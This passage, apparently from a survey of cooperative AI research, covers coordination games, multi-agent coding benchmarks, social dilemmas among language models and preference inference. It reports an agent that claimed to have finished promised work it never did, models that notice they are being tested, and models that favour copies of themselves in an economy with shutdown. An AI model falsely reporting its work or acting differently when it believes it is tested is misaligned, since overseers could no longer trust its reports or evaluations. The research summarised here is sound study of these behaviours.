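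### The odd lever

Hu and colleagues explain the failure with a simpler game. Ana and Ben, who have never met, each pull one of ten levers, and they get paid only if they pull the same one. If every lever pays 1 and nothing distinguishes the levers, Ana and Ben can only guess, and they earn 0.1 on average.

Now suppose that one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1. Let each player choose one of the nine with total probability *a*. They have no shared way to tell the nine apart, so each of these levers gets probability *a*/9. The players match on one of the nine with probability 9 × (*a*/9)² = *a*²/9, and on the odd lever with probability (1 − *a*)². Their average payoff is

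*a*²/9 + 0.9(1 − *a*)².

They earn about 0.11 if they always choose among the nine (*a* = 1) and 0.9 if they always choose the odd lever (*a* = 0). Every mixture earns less than 0.9. The odd lever would still be the best choice if it paid only 0.12.

Self-play leads to the opposite choice. An agent that practises with a copy of itself can settle on, say, the fourth lever and score 1 every time, so it has no reason to pull the one worth 0.9. Two agents that learned separately will probably have settled on different levers, so they score nothing when paired.

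A convention for strangers must not depend on arbitrary labels. "The fourth lever" relies on a numbering that Ben may not share, but he can find "the lever with the smaller reward" however the levers are numbered. Ana can test a plan by imagining that someone shuffles the labels. If following the plan would then lead her to a different lever, the plan isn't safe.

Other-play builds this test into training. The agent still practises with itself, but each side sees the game under its own random relabelling. In symbols, training maximises the average of

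J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged, where J is the expected score and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours. A code in which red means "play" and blue means "discard" breaks down under the shuffling, so training moves away from it.

Hu and colleagues combined other-play with an extra exercise, in which the agent also learned to predict whether each of its cards was playable:

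| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| SAD with both | 24.1 | 22.1 |

Other-play barely reduces agents' performance in self-play and greatly improves it with new partners, including people in a small trial. But card prediction alone helped slightly more. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards, which makes them less likely to develop private codes.

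Other-play also removes only the arbitrary choices that the programmer has listed. One agent trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect that code, but a new partner still won't understand it. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding all of a game's symmetries is computationally hard. They instead trained a series of agents, each learning to play well with the one a level below it. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar method without success, but it became competitive when Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time.

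### First meetings and longer ones

The lever game is an example of zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents meet for the first time and have no chance to adapt. Their designers may agree in advance on a general training method, such as other-play, but not on a strategy for the particular game.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines a broader problem, ad hoc teamwork, as designing agents that can work with new teammates without prior coordination. In a typical case, a robot joining an unfamiliar football team can usually watch its teammates and adjust, but it can't assume they were designed to play with strangers. Bard and colleagues proposed a Hanabi test along these lines, in which an agent sees ten games by its future teammates before joining them for one.

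The problem dates from about 2005, before today's language models. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests 32 of these models on mazes, alone and in pairs, to see whether they have learned to collaborate without specific training. It finds that models able to solve a maze alone do worse when they have to work with another model.

### Language models and "natural" conventions

Language models have one advantage over the strangers at the levers, because they learned from much of the same text. People often use shared associations to coordinate. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both head for the same landmark without having agreed on it, and game theorists call such a meeting place a focal point. A label that would be arbitrary to a Hanabi agent might therefore mean something to two language models.

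*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine small games. In one of them, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game, which earns the pair a point or less. The pair earns 10 if they share a code for the light, but without one, guessing from the light averages 0, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

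Many of the models took the risk of signaling with the light. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither code was better, but chose "on" for cat as the usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but when told this, it did so in only 5%. In the rest, it always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw.

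Stronger models weren't reliably better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy that the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking missed. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned more, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

Shared associations helped in some games. In one, models that wrote their strategies as computer code all matched A with 1 and C with 2, and earned more than older methods that ignore labels. But an association can also favor a different option from the one with the highest payoff. When one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest and another carried a big red arrow, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Alphabetical order is also unreliable, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes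 before *Katze* (cat) in German.

When Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, pairs of different models consistently removed the wall. The instruction reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made them too cautious in games where they could have worked out a code while playing. Developers could adopt such an instruction without revealing anything about their models, though they would have to agree on one.

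### Two agents, one program

The coordination problems in these games are deliberately small. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in ordinary programming. Their benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries in four programming languages. Each task pairs two features, such as a new option or a bug fix, that are compatible but usually affect the same code. The features are small, with an average of 52 changed lines each.

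Each agent sees only its own feature and works on a separate copy of the program. The two can send messages at any time, and each can take up to 100 actions. A standard tool then merges their changes, and a small model resolves trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. For comparison, one agent builds both features alone, so the total workload is the same.

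| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

These percentages come from the counts of solved tasks. Khatua and colleagues report an average loss of 30% in their abstract and a loss of 41% after adjusting for difficulty. Adding up the raw counts for the five models gives a loss of about 46%. The second agent made results worse on all three measures, and the loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

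Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' actions but made no significant difference to success. They reduced merge conflicts for most models. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29% of pairs had a conflict, compared with 51% otherwise. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that didn't work together. In one case, two agents divided up the file successfully but never discussed which values their code should use.

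Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts by hand and sorted them by cause:

- **Expectation, 42%.** One agent explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- **Commitment, 32%.** An agent didn't do what it had promised. One promised a check at particular lines and later reported it finished, but the merged program didn't contain it.
- **Communication, 26%.** The agents never exchanged what they needed to know. One asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

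The shares are rough, since they come from only fifty cases and deciding on a cause takes judgement. But nearly three quarters of the failures came after the agents had exchanged plans or promises, so more messages alone would probably not fix them. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training plays a part. Models learn to distrust claims they can't check, but an agent that can't see its partner's copy has to rely on such claims.

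Larger groups did worse still. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Part of this drop would be expected if each new agent added another feature that had to work. If each feature had an 83% chance of working, independent of the others, which fits the result for two agents, three features would all work 57% of the time and four 47%, both higher than the actual success rates.

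### When a team beats a single agent

Stronger models have narrowed the gap between one agent and two on CooperBench, but changes in the set-up make the comparison uncertain. In an unsigned May 2026 report under the project's name, CooperBench (2026), one GPT-5.5 agent solved 56% of the tasks, while two agents that could fetch each other's code solved 51%. In about a third of those pairs, both agents submitted the same code, often with one of the features missing.

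A more structured team reached 61%. One agent acted as lead, and the two shared a task list and a scratchpad. After the other agent finished, the lead combined both features and ran the tests again. In smaller trials of about 50 tasks, the number solved fell from 31 to 15 without the scratchpad and to 20 without the task list. The team's median time was 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for the single agent, because the extra work roughly doubled the lead's time.

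A gain of five points is weak evidence of a real advantage. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared equivalent set-ups on a different benchmark and found gaps from −3 to +18 points, though there should have been no real difference. The same caution applies to *DrugCoding* (2026), a programming agent for drug discovery, whose team version averaged 97.35% and single-agent version 96.79%. The team version was ahead with only four of the seven models.

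Even with recent models, pairs of agents with no set structure for working together still struggle when their tasks conflict. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests to change the same program. One request might be to ignore capitalization when sorting a list, and the other to allow sorting in reverse. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied them 62% of the time when they called for clashing edits to the same code, and 86% when the two pieces of code only had to fit together. Two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, succeeded 16% and 57% of the time. Telling them about each other made little difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right things, but they read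 messages too late or didn't follow through on what they had agreed.

Mediratta and colleagues kept only tasks in which adding one solution to the other, or working on one request alone, would fail. Their figures therefore measure how agents handle conflicts, but not how often conflicts occur in ordinary work.

Teams have the clearest advantage on much larger jobs. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents build whole programs, some thousands of lines long, from written descriptions. A leader divided the program into modules and gave them to three workers. Each worker recorded what its module would offer the others, such as a function's name and inputs, instead of sending free-form messages. These records served as agreements, and the surrounding software rejected code that visibly broke them. If a worker changed an agreement, workers who relied on it couldn't finish until they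 had read the new version.

This team's test pass rate, averaged over several models and three benchmarks, was 10.6% higher than a single agent's and 28.2% higher than that of a team whose agents messaged each other freely. The team that messaged freely did worse than a single agent, even on work large enough to divide. These results fit the causes that Khatua and colleagues found, because the software enforces promises that agents had forgotten or ignored.

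A single agent has all the information about a job in one place, which helps more on small jobs than on large ones. When two 50-line features affect the same code, dividing the work mainly creates chances for misunderstanding. A whole program can overload one agent, and it is easier to divide because its modules connect at relatively few points, which software can check. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "coordination tax" for the burden of compressing shared information into messages. It notes that teams of up to five agents kept improving on short, self-contained programming problems, but that this pattern didn't carry over to tasks that require long interaction with an environment.

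The tax also appears outside programming. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for teams of simulated robots, average success fell from 48.8% with two robots to 43.1% with four. Planning improved when one planner received all the robots' observations, which removes much of the need to coordinate. Mathematical proof search suits separate agents better. Mediratta and colleagues cite it as a problem on which large teams of agents that know about each other have already worked, and a program can check each finished piece of a formal proof regardless of which agent wrote it.

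## Do AI agents cooperate when their interests partly conflict?

The programming agents failed each other through misunderstanding and neglect, and neither gained anything by it. In a social dilemma, by contrast, each agent gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ana and Ben each received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 1.5 and the other received −0.5. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1.5.

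Someone who cares only about her own payoff won't give up that 0.5 to help a stranger in a single round. She may do so if the two will meet again, if other people will hear what she did, or if both can sign a binding agreement. Language models can use all three, but they use some much better than others.

### Repeated play

Suppose Ana and Ben play round after round. For Ana, a payoff in the next round counts *d* times as much as the same payoff now, where *d* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. *d* can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round.

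Ben cooperates until Ana defects, and after that he always defects. If Ana cooperates throughout, her payoffs are worth

1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*).

If she betrays him now, she gets 1.5 once and then 0 in every later round, because both then defect forever. Cooperating is at least as good if 1/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1.5, which means *d* ≥ 1/3. At *d* = 0.8, cooperating is worth 5 and betraying is worth 1.5, so the temptation is small.

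Repetition can sustain cooperation only if nobody knows which round is the last. In a known last round, the players have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Knowing this, they also defect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Even when the last round is unknown, permanent defection is still an equilibrium, because if Ben always defects whatever Ana does, her best reply is to always defect too.

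Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 62, from people who had seen the results of the first. A simple program, tit-for-tat, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it never defects first. It won because many different programs settled into long runs of cooperation with it, while more aggressive entries lowered each other's scores.

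If Ben plays tit-for-tat, Ana could defect once and then return to cooperating. She would gain 0.5 in the first round and lose 1.5 in the next, when she cooperates while Ben retaliates. She loses overall if 1.5*d* is more than 0.5, so the threshold is again one third. But if two players both use tit-for-tat and one defects by accident, they then take turns punishing each other. Tit-for-tat's victories also depended on which other programs entered, and it would have finished last in a field of programs that always defect.

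### Reputation, contracts and readable code

Ana may never meet Ben again, but she might still help him if Cleo will hear about it and treat her better for it. In the simplest version, each person has a score that rises when she helps and falls when she refuses, and others help her only if her score is high enough. According to *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), free riders can't undermine this rule when *qb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost of helping, *b* is the benefit to the other person and *q* is the chance of knowing that person's score. With a cost of 0.5 and a benefit of 1.5, *q* has to be more than one third.

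People who help everyone, including free riders, do as well as those who follow the rule, but if these unconditional helpers become common, free riders do well again. Under more stable norms, people judge a refusal by its reason, so refusing to help someone with a bad reputation doesn't harm one's own.

Binding arrangements can produce cooperation in a single round. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study two of them in *CoopEval*. The first is a mediator that Ana and Ben can each let choose their move. They both know that it will cooperate for both if both delegate, and defect for anyone who delegates alone. If Ben delegates, Ana gets 1 by delegating and 0 by defecting on her own. If he doesn't, delegating gives her the same result as defecting herself, because the mediator defects for her. Delegating is therefore never the worse choice.

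A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose Ana and Ben sign one that requires a lone defector to pay the other player 0.6. Defecting against a cooperator now brings Ana 0.9, compared with 1 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector brings her 0.1, compared with 0 for defecting too. She should therefore cooperate whatever Ben does, and any payment above 0.5 has this effect. However, both players have to agree to the contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that payments each player promises without the other's consent can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

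Programs can also cooperate in a way people can't, by reading each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program that sees the other's code before choosing a move. Ana's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If Ben submits the same program, both get 1. If he submits anything else, hers defects and he gets 0 at best. Neither can gain by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. They cooperate even in a single round, without outside enforcement.

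The two programs have to match exactly. If Ben writes the same idea in slightly different words, both programs defect, much as separately trained Hanabi agents failed because of their private codes. Nobody can read the billions of numbers in a language model this way. But a model may be told that its partner is a copy of itself. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out that knowing they are similar could help agents cooperate by the same logic.

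### A shared lake and a game of gifts

Two experiments from 2024 put groups of language models into dilemmas of this sort. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model fish in one lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good. Starting from a full lake, the agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely, but if they take 12 tons each, the stock recovers to only 80 tons by the next month.

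Most of the 15 models never lasted the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47%. Many smaller models emptied the lake in the first month.

The main cause seems to have been poor foresight. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and survival improved when a line added to the prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), that line stated that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. It therefore appealed to a moral principle and also gave the agents the result of a calculation they had been getting wrong.

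The cooperation that developed was fragile. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate dropped from 53% to 33%, though in some runs the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

GovSim has had several successors. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in a GovSim commons and cites other experiments with sanctions, reputation and elected leaders.

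Vallinder and Hughes tested the effect of reputation with a gift-giving game. Twelve copies of a model start with 10 units each. In every round the agents pair off, and one agent in each pair can give up any amount. The other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient can't return the gift directly, but donors see how the recipient has treated others recently. After 12 rounds the six richest agents survive. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join the next generation. The experiment ran for ten generations.

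Over the generations, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more, copies of GPT-4o gave less, and copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable increase. The Claude agents developed increasingly complex ways to punish free riders, and they did even better when they could give up some of their own resources to punish others. But results varied between runs of the same model, apparently because the first generation wrote different strategies.

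Selection may not have caused the rise in giving. A model might write a more generous strategy with each revision, which would increase giving even if the survivors were chosen at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this objection and includes a condition without selection in its own experiment. The donor game had no such condition.

### Which mechanisms restore cooperation

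These models are now old, and each experiment used only one kind of dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues tested newer models on four dilemmas, comparing the effects of repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. The dilemmas were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests and the other can share the proceeds or keep them, and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, with a $2 bonus for whoever named it and a $2 penalty for the other. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both end up at $2.

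The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. In repeated play, there was an 80% chance of another round after each one. The table scales payoffs so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average over all six models | After better earners have replaced worse ones |
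|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with the records of the partner's partners too | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The right-hand column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. The last cooperators disappear if there is no mechanism, but with one in place, the models that play badly disappear and the rest cooperate almost all the time. This is especially encouraging for repetition, which needs no outside enforcement.

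Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. Earlier studies had linked defection to reasoning models, but here the models that didn't reason defected as well. The exception was GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games and had the lowest payoffs.

The models responded to reputation in surprising ways, though in theory all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the calculation with *d* recommends. More information about a partner's history made the results worse. Tewolde and colleagues note that people, too, often judge reputations by simple rules that leave out such details.

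Contracts did best, even though the models had to draft them. Each model proposed a contract, all of them voted, and the winning proposal took effect if everyone accepted it, so one good draft was usually enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did.

The gains were uneven, however. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude earned 56% and GPT-4o 45%. A model can exceed 100% by collecting payments from the others or by defecting while they cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice with contracts. The experiment also assumed that every contract would be enforced, at no cost and without dispute. Agents that trade on the internet would need someone to enforce their contracts, so 80% should be read as an upper limit for these models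 rather than a forecast.

### Unfamiliar partners and situations

Each of these tests covers a known game with known rules, but cooperative intelligence requires more breadth. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal definition that makes this breadth measurable.

Smith and colleagues started from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They added that the agent must also do well with a wide range of co-players, and they counted only mutual gains as goals.

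Smith and colleagues write a scenario as *G* = ⟨*E*, *ρ*, *m*⟩, where *E* is the environment with its rules, *ρ* is the strategy of the background players, and *m* specifies who is in the majority. The agent under test, or focal agent, follows a strategy *π* and receives a score *s*(*G*, *π*). Smith and colleagues compare agents over a set of scenarios rather than combining all environments into one weighted sum, as Legg and Hutter did.

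Cooperation can fail whether an agent is in the majority or the minority. In "resident" scenarios, most players are copies of the focal agent and a few are outsiders, which tests whether its way of cooperating survives contact with players who don't share it. In "visitor" scenarios, the focal agent is alone among other players and has to work out their customs.

The scoring uses the focal agent's own result as a measure of its cooperation, which avoids the difficult problem of comparing one player's welfare with another's. This works because the designers chose scenarios in which they already knew what cooperative behaviour would look like, and in which the focal agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain.

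A contest in 2024 put this into practice with Concordia, a program in which agents act by describing in ordinary language what they want to do and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. There were five environments:

- friends choosing a pub, each with a favourite, when some pubs may be closed
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
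- contestants on a reality show playing small games such as Chicken and the Stag Hunt

Twenty-five teams submitted agents, which all ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the surrounding code for memory, prompts and calculations. They could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 new ones with co-players they hadn't seen.

The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). Most agents did no better than a simple baseline called the rational agent, and only five were clearly better. Scores varied greatly by scenario, and in one they came close to 0.9.

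Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to need. The expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these labels: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion, while the weakest were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Some agents also lost track of their goals or did not act as they had said they would.

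A final round showed how much an agent's result depends on the other players. The top agents played each other, and the leader from the first stage came last of six, behind the baseline. The winner had placed fourth in the first stage. Its designers had told it to look for common ground among the other players while still considering its own expected profit.

These scores are a poor guide to the best current systems, because Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024. Several teams also reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so part of the failure was overfitting. The overfitting is still informative, because an agent that cooperates only in situations its designers prepared it for does not meet the definition of cooperative intelligence.

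### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A high Concordia score shows that an agent can find joint gains when doing so serves its own interests. A selfish agent with good judgement would score as well as a generous one, but the two might behave very differently if they could gain by cheating.

The two agents would have the same capability but different propensities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* lists several, including vengefulness, spite and a preference for a certain idea of fairness. Some propensities can help or harm depending on the setting. A tendency to punish keeps free riders in check, as in the donor game, but it can also prolong a feud. More generosity is not always better either, because few people would deploy an agent that always cooperates and lets anyone exploit it.

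*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers test questions for 28 propensities, each on a scale from −3 to +3. It treats cooperativeness, a preference for joint outcomes, as separate from competitiveness, a preference for being ahead of others. A good football player may be high in both. The questions are still rough, since a language model judging which range of the scale each one tested matched the intended range exactly in only 30.5% of cases, though it was within one level at both ends in 83%.

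Observers often can't identify an agent's propensities from its behaviour alone. In the incident at Hugging Face, some agents appeared to give up part of their own chance of success to help the group. Perrault and Wilder point out that these agents may have valued the group's success for its own sake, or may have helped only because the others shared their goal. In the second case, they would stop helping once their goals diverged.

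Perrault and Wilder tried to separate models' motives for generosity in an invented economy. A model earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits a round to keep running. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down for good. It chooses among packages that set the credits or tasks it and another model receive. The researchers described the other model in different ways, for example as the chooser's own "continuation", as a "fork", as a model with similar goals, or as one that spends its spare credits on video games. They also varied whether future partners would see the choice. If a model is more generous when they will, reputation is probably one of its motives; otherwise, its generosity needs another explanation.

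GPT-5.6 Sol gave more when its choices were public. When they were private, it valued another model's credits as highly as its own if that model was a continuation of itself, a fork of itself, or a model with similar goals. It would often accept its own shutdown to bring a continuation 10,000 extra credits but almost never did so for a fork, even though the two descriptions differed only in that word. GLM 5.3 behaved in broadly similar ways.

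Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone, though it showed less sympathy for the model with the video games. It valued others' credits as much as its own, accepted shutdown so that another model could continue, and took less appealing tasks so that the other model could have better ones. Publicity hardly changed this, so Perrault and Wilder attribute most of its generosity to something other than expected returns.

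In a third setting, the prompt described the situation as an evaluation that would be repeated many times and scored by the average number of credits a model earned. A model could gain by cooperating with its copies, whose choices it can predict. This is close to the reasoning behind program equilibrium. Only Fable did this, favouring its copies over other models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 mostly took the credits immediately available to them.

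Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter such results, as the difference between "continuation" and "fork" illustrates. The findings so far describe how these models behave in one artificial setting and may not reflect lasting dispositions.

### Do models just recite the textbook?

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may recognise it and repeat the familiar lesson that cooperation is wise. Its answer would then be little evidence of how it would act in an unfamiliar deal.

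The results of Tewolde and colleagues contradict the simplest form of this objection. When prompted to maximise their own points in a single round, the newer models defected. They cooperated mainly when a mechanism made it worthwhile, and their explanations most often mentioned their own payoff or the equilibrium.

But textbooks also teach that self-interested players defect in one round and may cooperate in many, so the models could be repeating what textbooks say. Some evidence supports this. The models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or because it appears often in the training text. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, even when they would meet the same partners again. Repetition of textbooks is a less likely explanation for the contracts,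 because the models had to write terms to suit particular payoffs.

The story used to present the problem also affects how well models do. Besides the fishing lake, GovSim has versions with a shared pasture and a polluted river. All three use the same mathematics, but the models did better with the lake. Piatti and colleagues suggest that this is because the other two involve a second quantity, such as sheep as well as grass.

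Models may also behave well because they realise that someone is testing them. Perrault and Wilder looked for mentions of this in the models' stated reasons. When choices were private, they found mentions of a test or simulation in 19% of GLM 5.3's responses and 4% of Fable's. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they found them in only 4 of 400 responses across all settings. These figures are minimums, because most responses didn't mention an evaluation even when the prompt stated outright that it was one. A more direct check would be to give a model the same payoffs twice, once as the Prisoner's Dilemma and once as, say, two suppliers deciding whether to share a warehouse, and see whether its choice changes.

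## Why is it hard for a machine to infer what a person wants?

In the experiments with social dilemmas, the researchers told most of the models what to maximise. A machine that helps a person doesn't get instructions that complete. Ana can ask a household robot to tidy the kitchen, but she won't list everything it shouldn't throw away. The robot has to infer the rest from what she says and does, which researchers call preference inference.

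More data would help the robot only up to a point. Even if it had watched Ana in every possible situation and could predict her every move, it could not infer her goals without assuming something about how she turns them into choices.

### From choices to goals

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from the behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for this in their 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

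The learner knows which situations can arise, which actions are possible in each, and where each action leads. It observes a person's actions and assumes she pursues her goals as well as possible. It then searches for a reward function, a rule that scores every situation or action, under which no other behavior would have earned her more.

The same behaviour can fit many different goals. Suppose Ana makes coffee every morning when she could make tea. A reward of 1 for coffee and 0 for tea fits this behaviour. So does 100 for coffee and 99 for tea, or a reward for the hotter drink, if the coffee happens to be hotter. A reward of 0 for everything also fits, because if Ana values all outcomes equally, any choice is optimal. That reward would fit anyone's behaviour, so a robot can't use it to work out what Ana wants.

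Ng and Russell described the whole set of rewards that fit a given behaviour, but a robot has to choose one. Early methods chose the reward under which the person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, which excludes the trivial goal. Experiments can exclude other goals. For example, if someone makes the tea hotter than the coffee and Ana still chooses coffee, she isn't after heat. Some ambiguity always remains, because doubling every reward or adding 5 to all of them leaves Ana's ranking unchanged, but this doesn't matter when the robot only needs the ranking.

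All of this assumes that Ana always makes the best choice for herself, and people don't.

### One choice, three explanations

Much later work assumes that people usually pick what is better for them but sometimes slip. In a common version, the probability that a person picks A over B is

1/(1 + exp(−*bD*)),

where *D* is how much better A is for her and *b* is how reliably she chooses. If *b* is 0, she might as well toss a coin. If *b* is large, she nearly always picks the better option.

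Suppose Ana picks A 88% of the time. At least three explanations fit:

| *D* | *b* | *bD* | Chance of picking A | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | Ana likes A much better and chooses a little carelessly |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | Ana likes A somewhat better and chooses carefully |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 | Ana likes B better and tends to pick what she likes less |

Ten thousand more choices between A and B would let the robot estimate more precisely that *bD* is 2, but it still couldn't separate *b* from *D*. Whether *D* is 1 or 2 doesn't matter if the robot only has to hand Ana one of the two, but it does if the robot must weigh her liking for A against a cost or someone else's wishes. If *D* is −2, the robot should hand her B.

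Observing more of Ana's choices helps a little. Suppose she also picks B over C 73% of the time, which makes that product about 1. If she is equally reliable in both choices, the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, whatever *b* is. But the robot still can't tell whether she likes A best or C best. If her reliability differs between the two choices, it can't trust the ratio either.

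A negative *b* sounds less absurd as a description of a single habit than of a whole person. Someone who smokes every day and says she wants to stop may prefer smoking and misdescribe herself, or she may prefer stopping and reliably do the opposite, and her smoking is consistent with both explanations.

### Why simple explanations don't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p* that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. A pair of planner and reward function fits if *p*(*R*) is the behaviour the observer sees. They assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so the problem can't come from a lack of data.

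Even then, every possible reward function fits the behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Without further information, a machine therefore can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, under some possible reward function it loses at least half as much as it could in the worst case.

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when two theories fit the same data. "Ana likes coffee" seems simpler than "Ana hates coffee and always does what she hates". Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and found that some very silly explanations are among the shortest:

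- Ana wants nothing at all and just behaves as she does.
- Ana wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and succeeds.
- Ana wants to avoid exactly what she does in each situation, and always fails.

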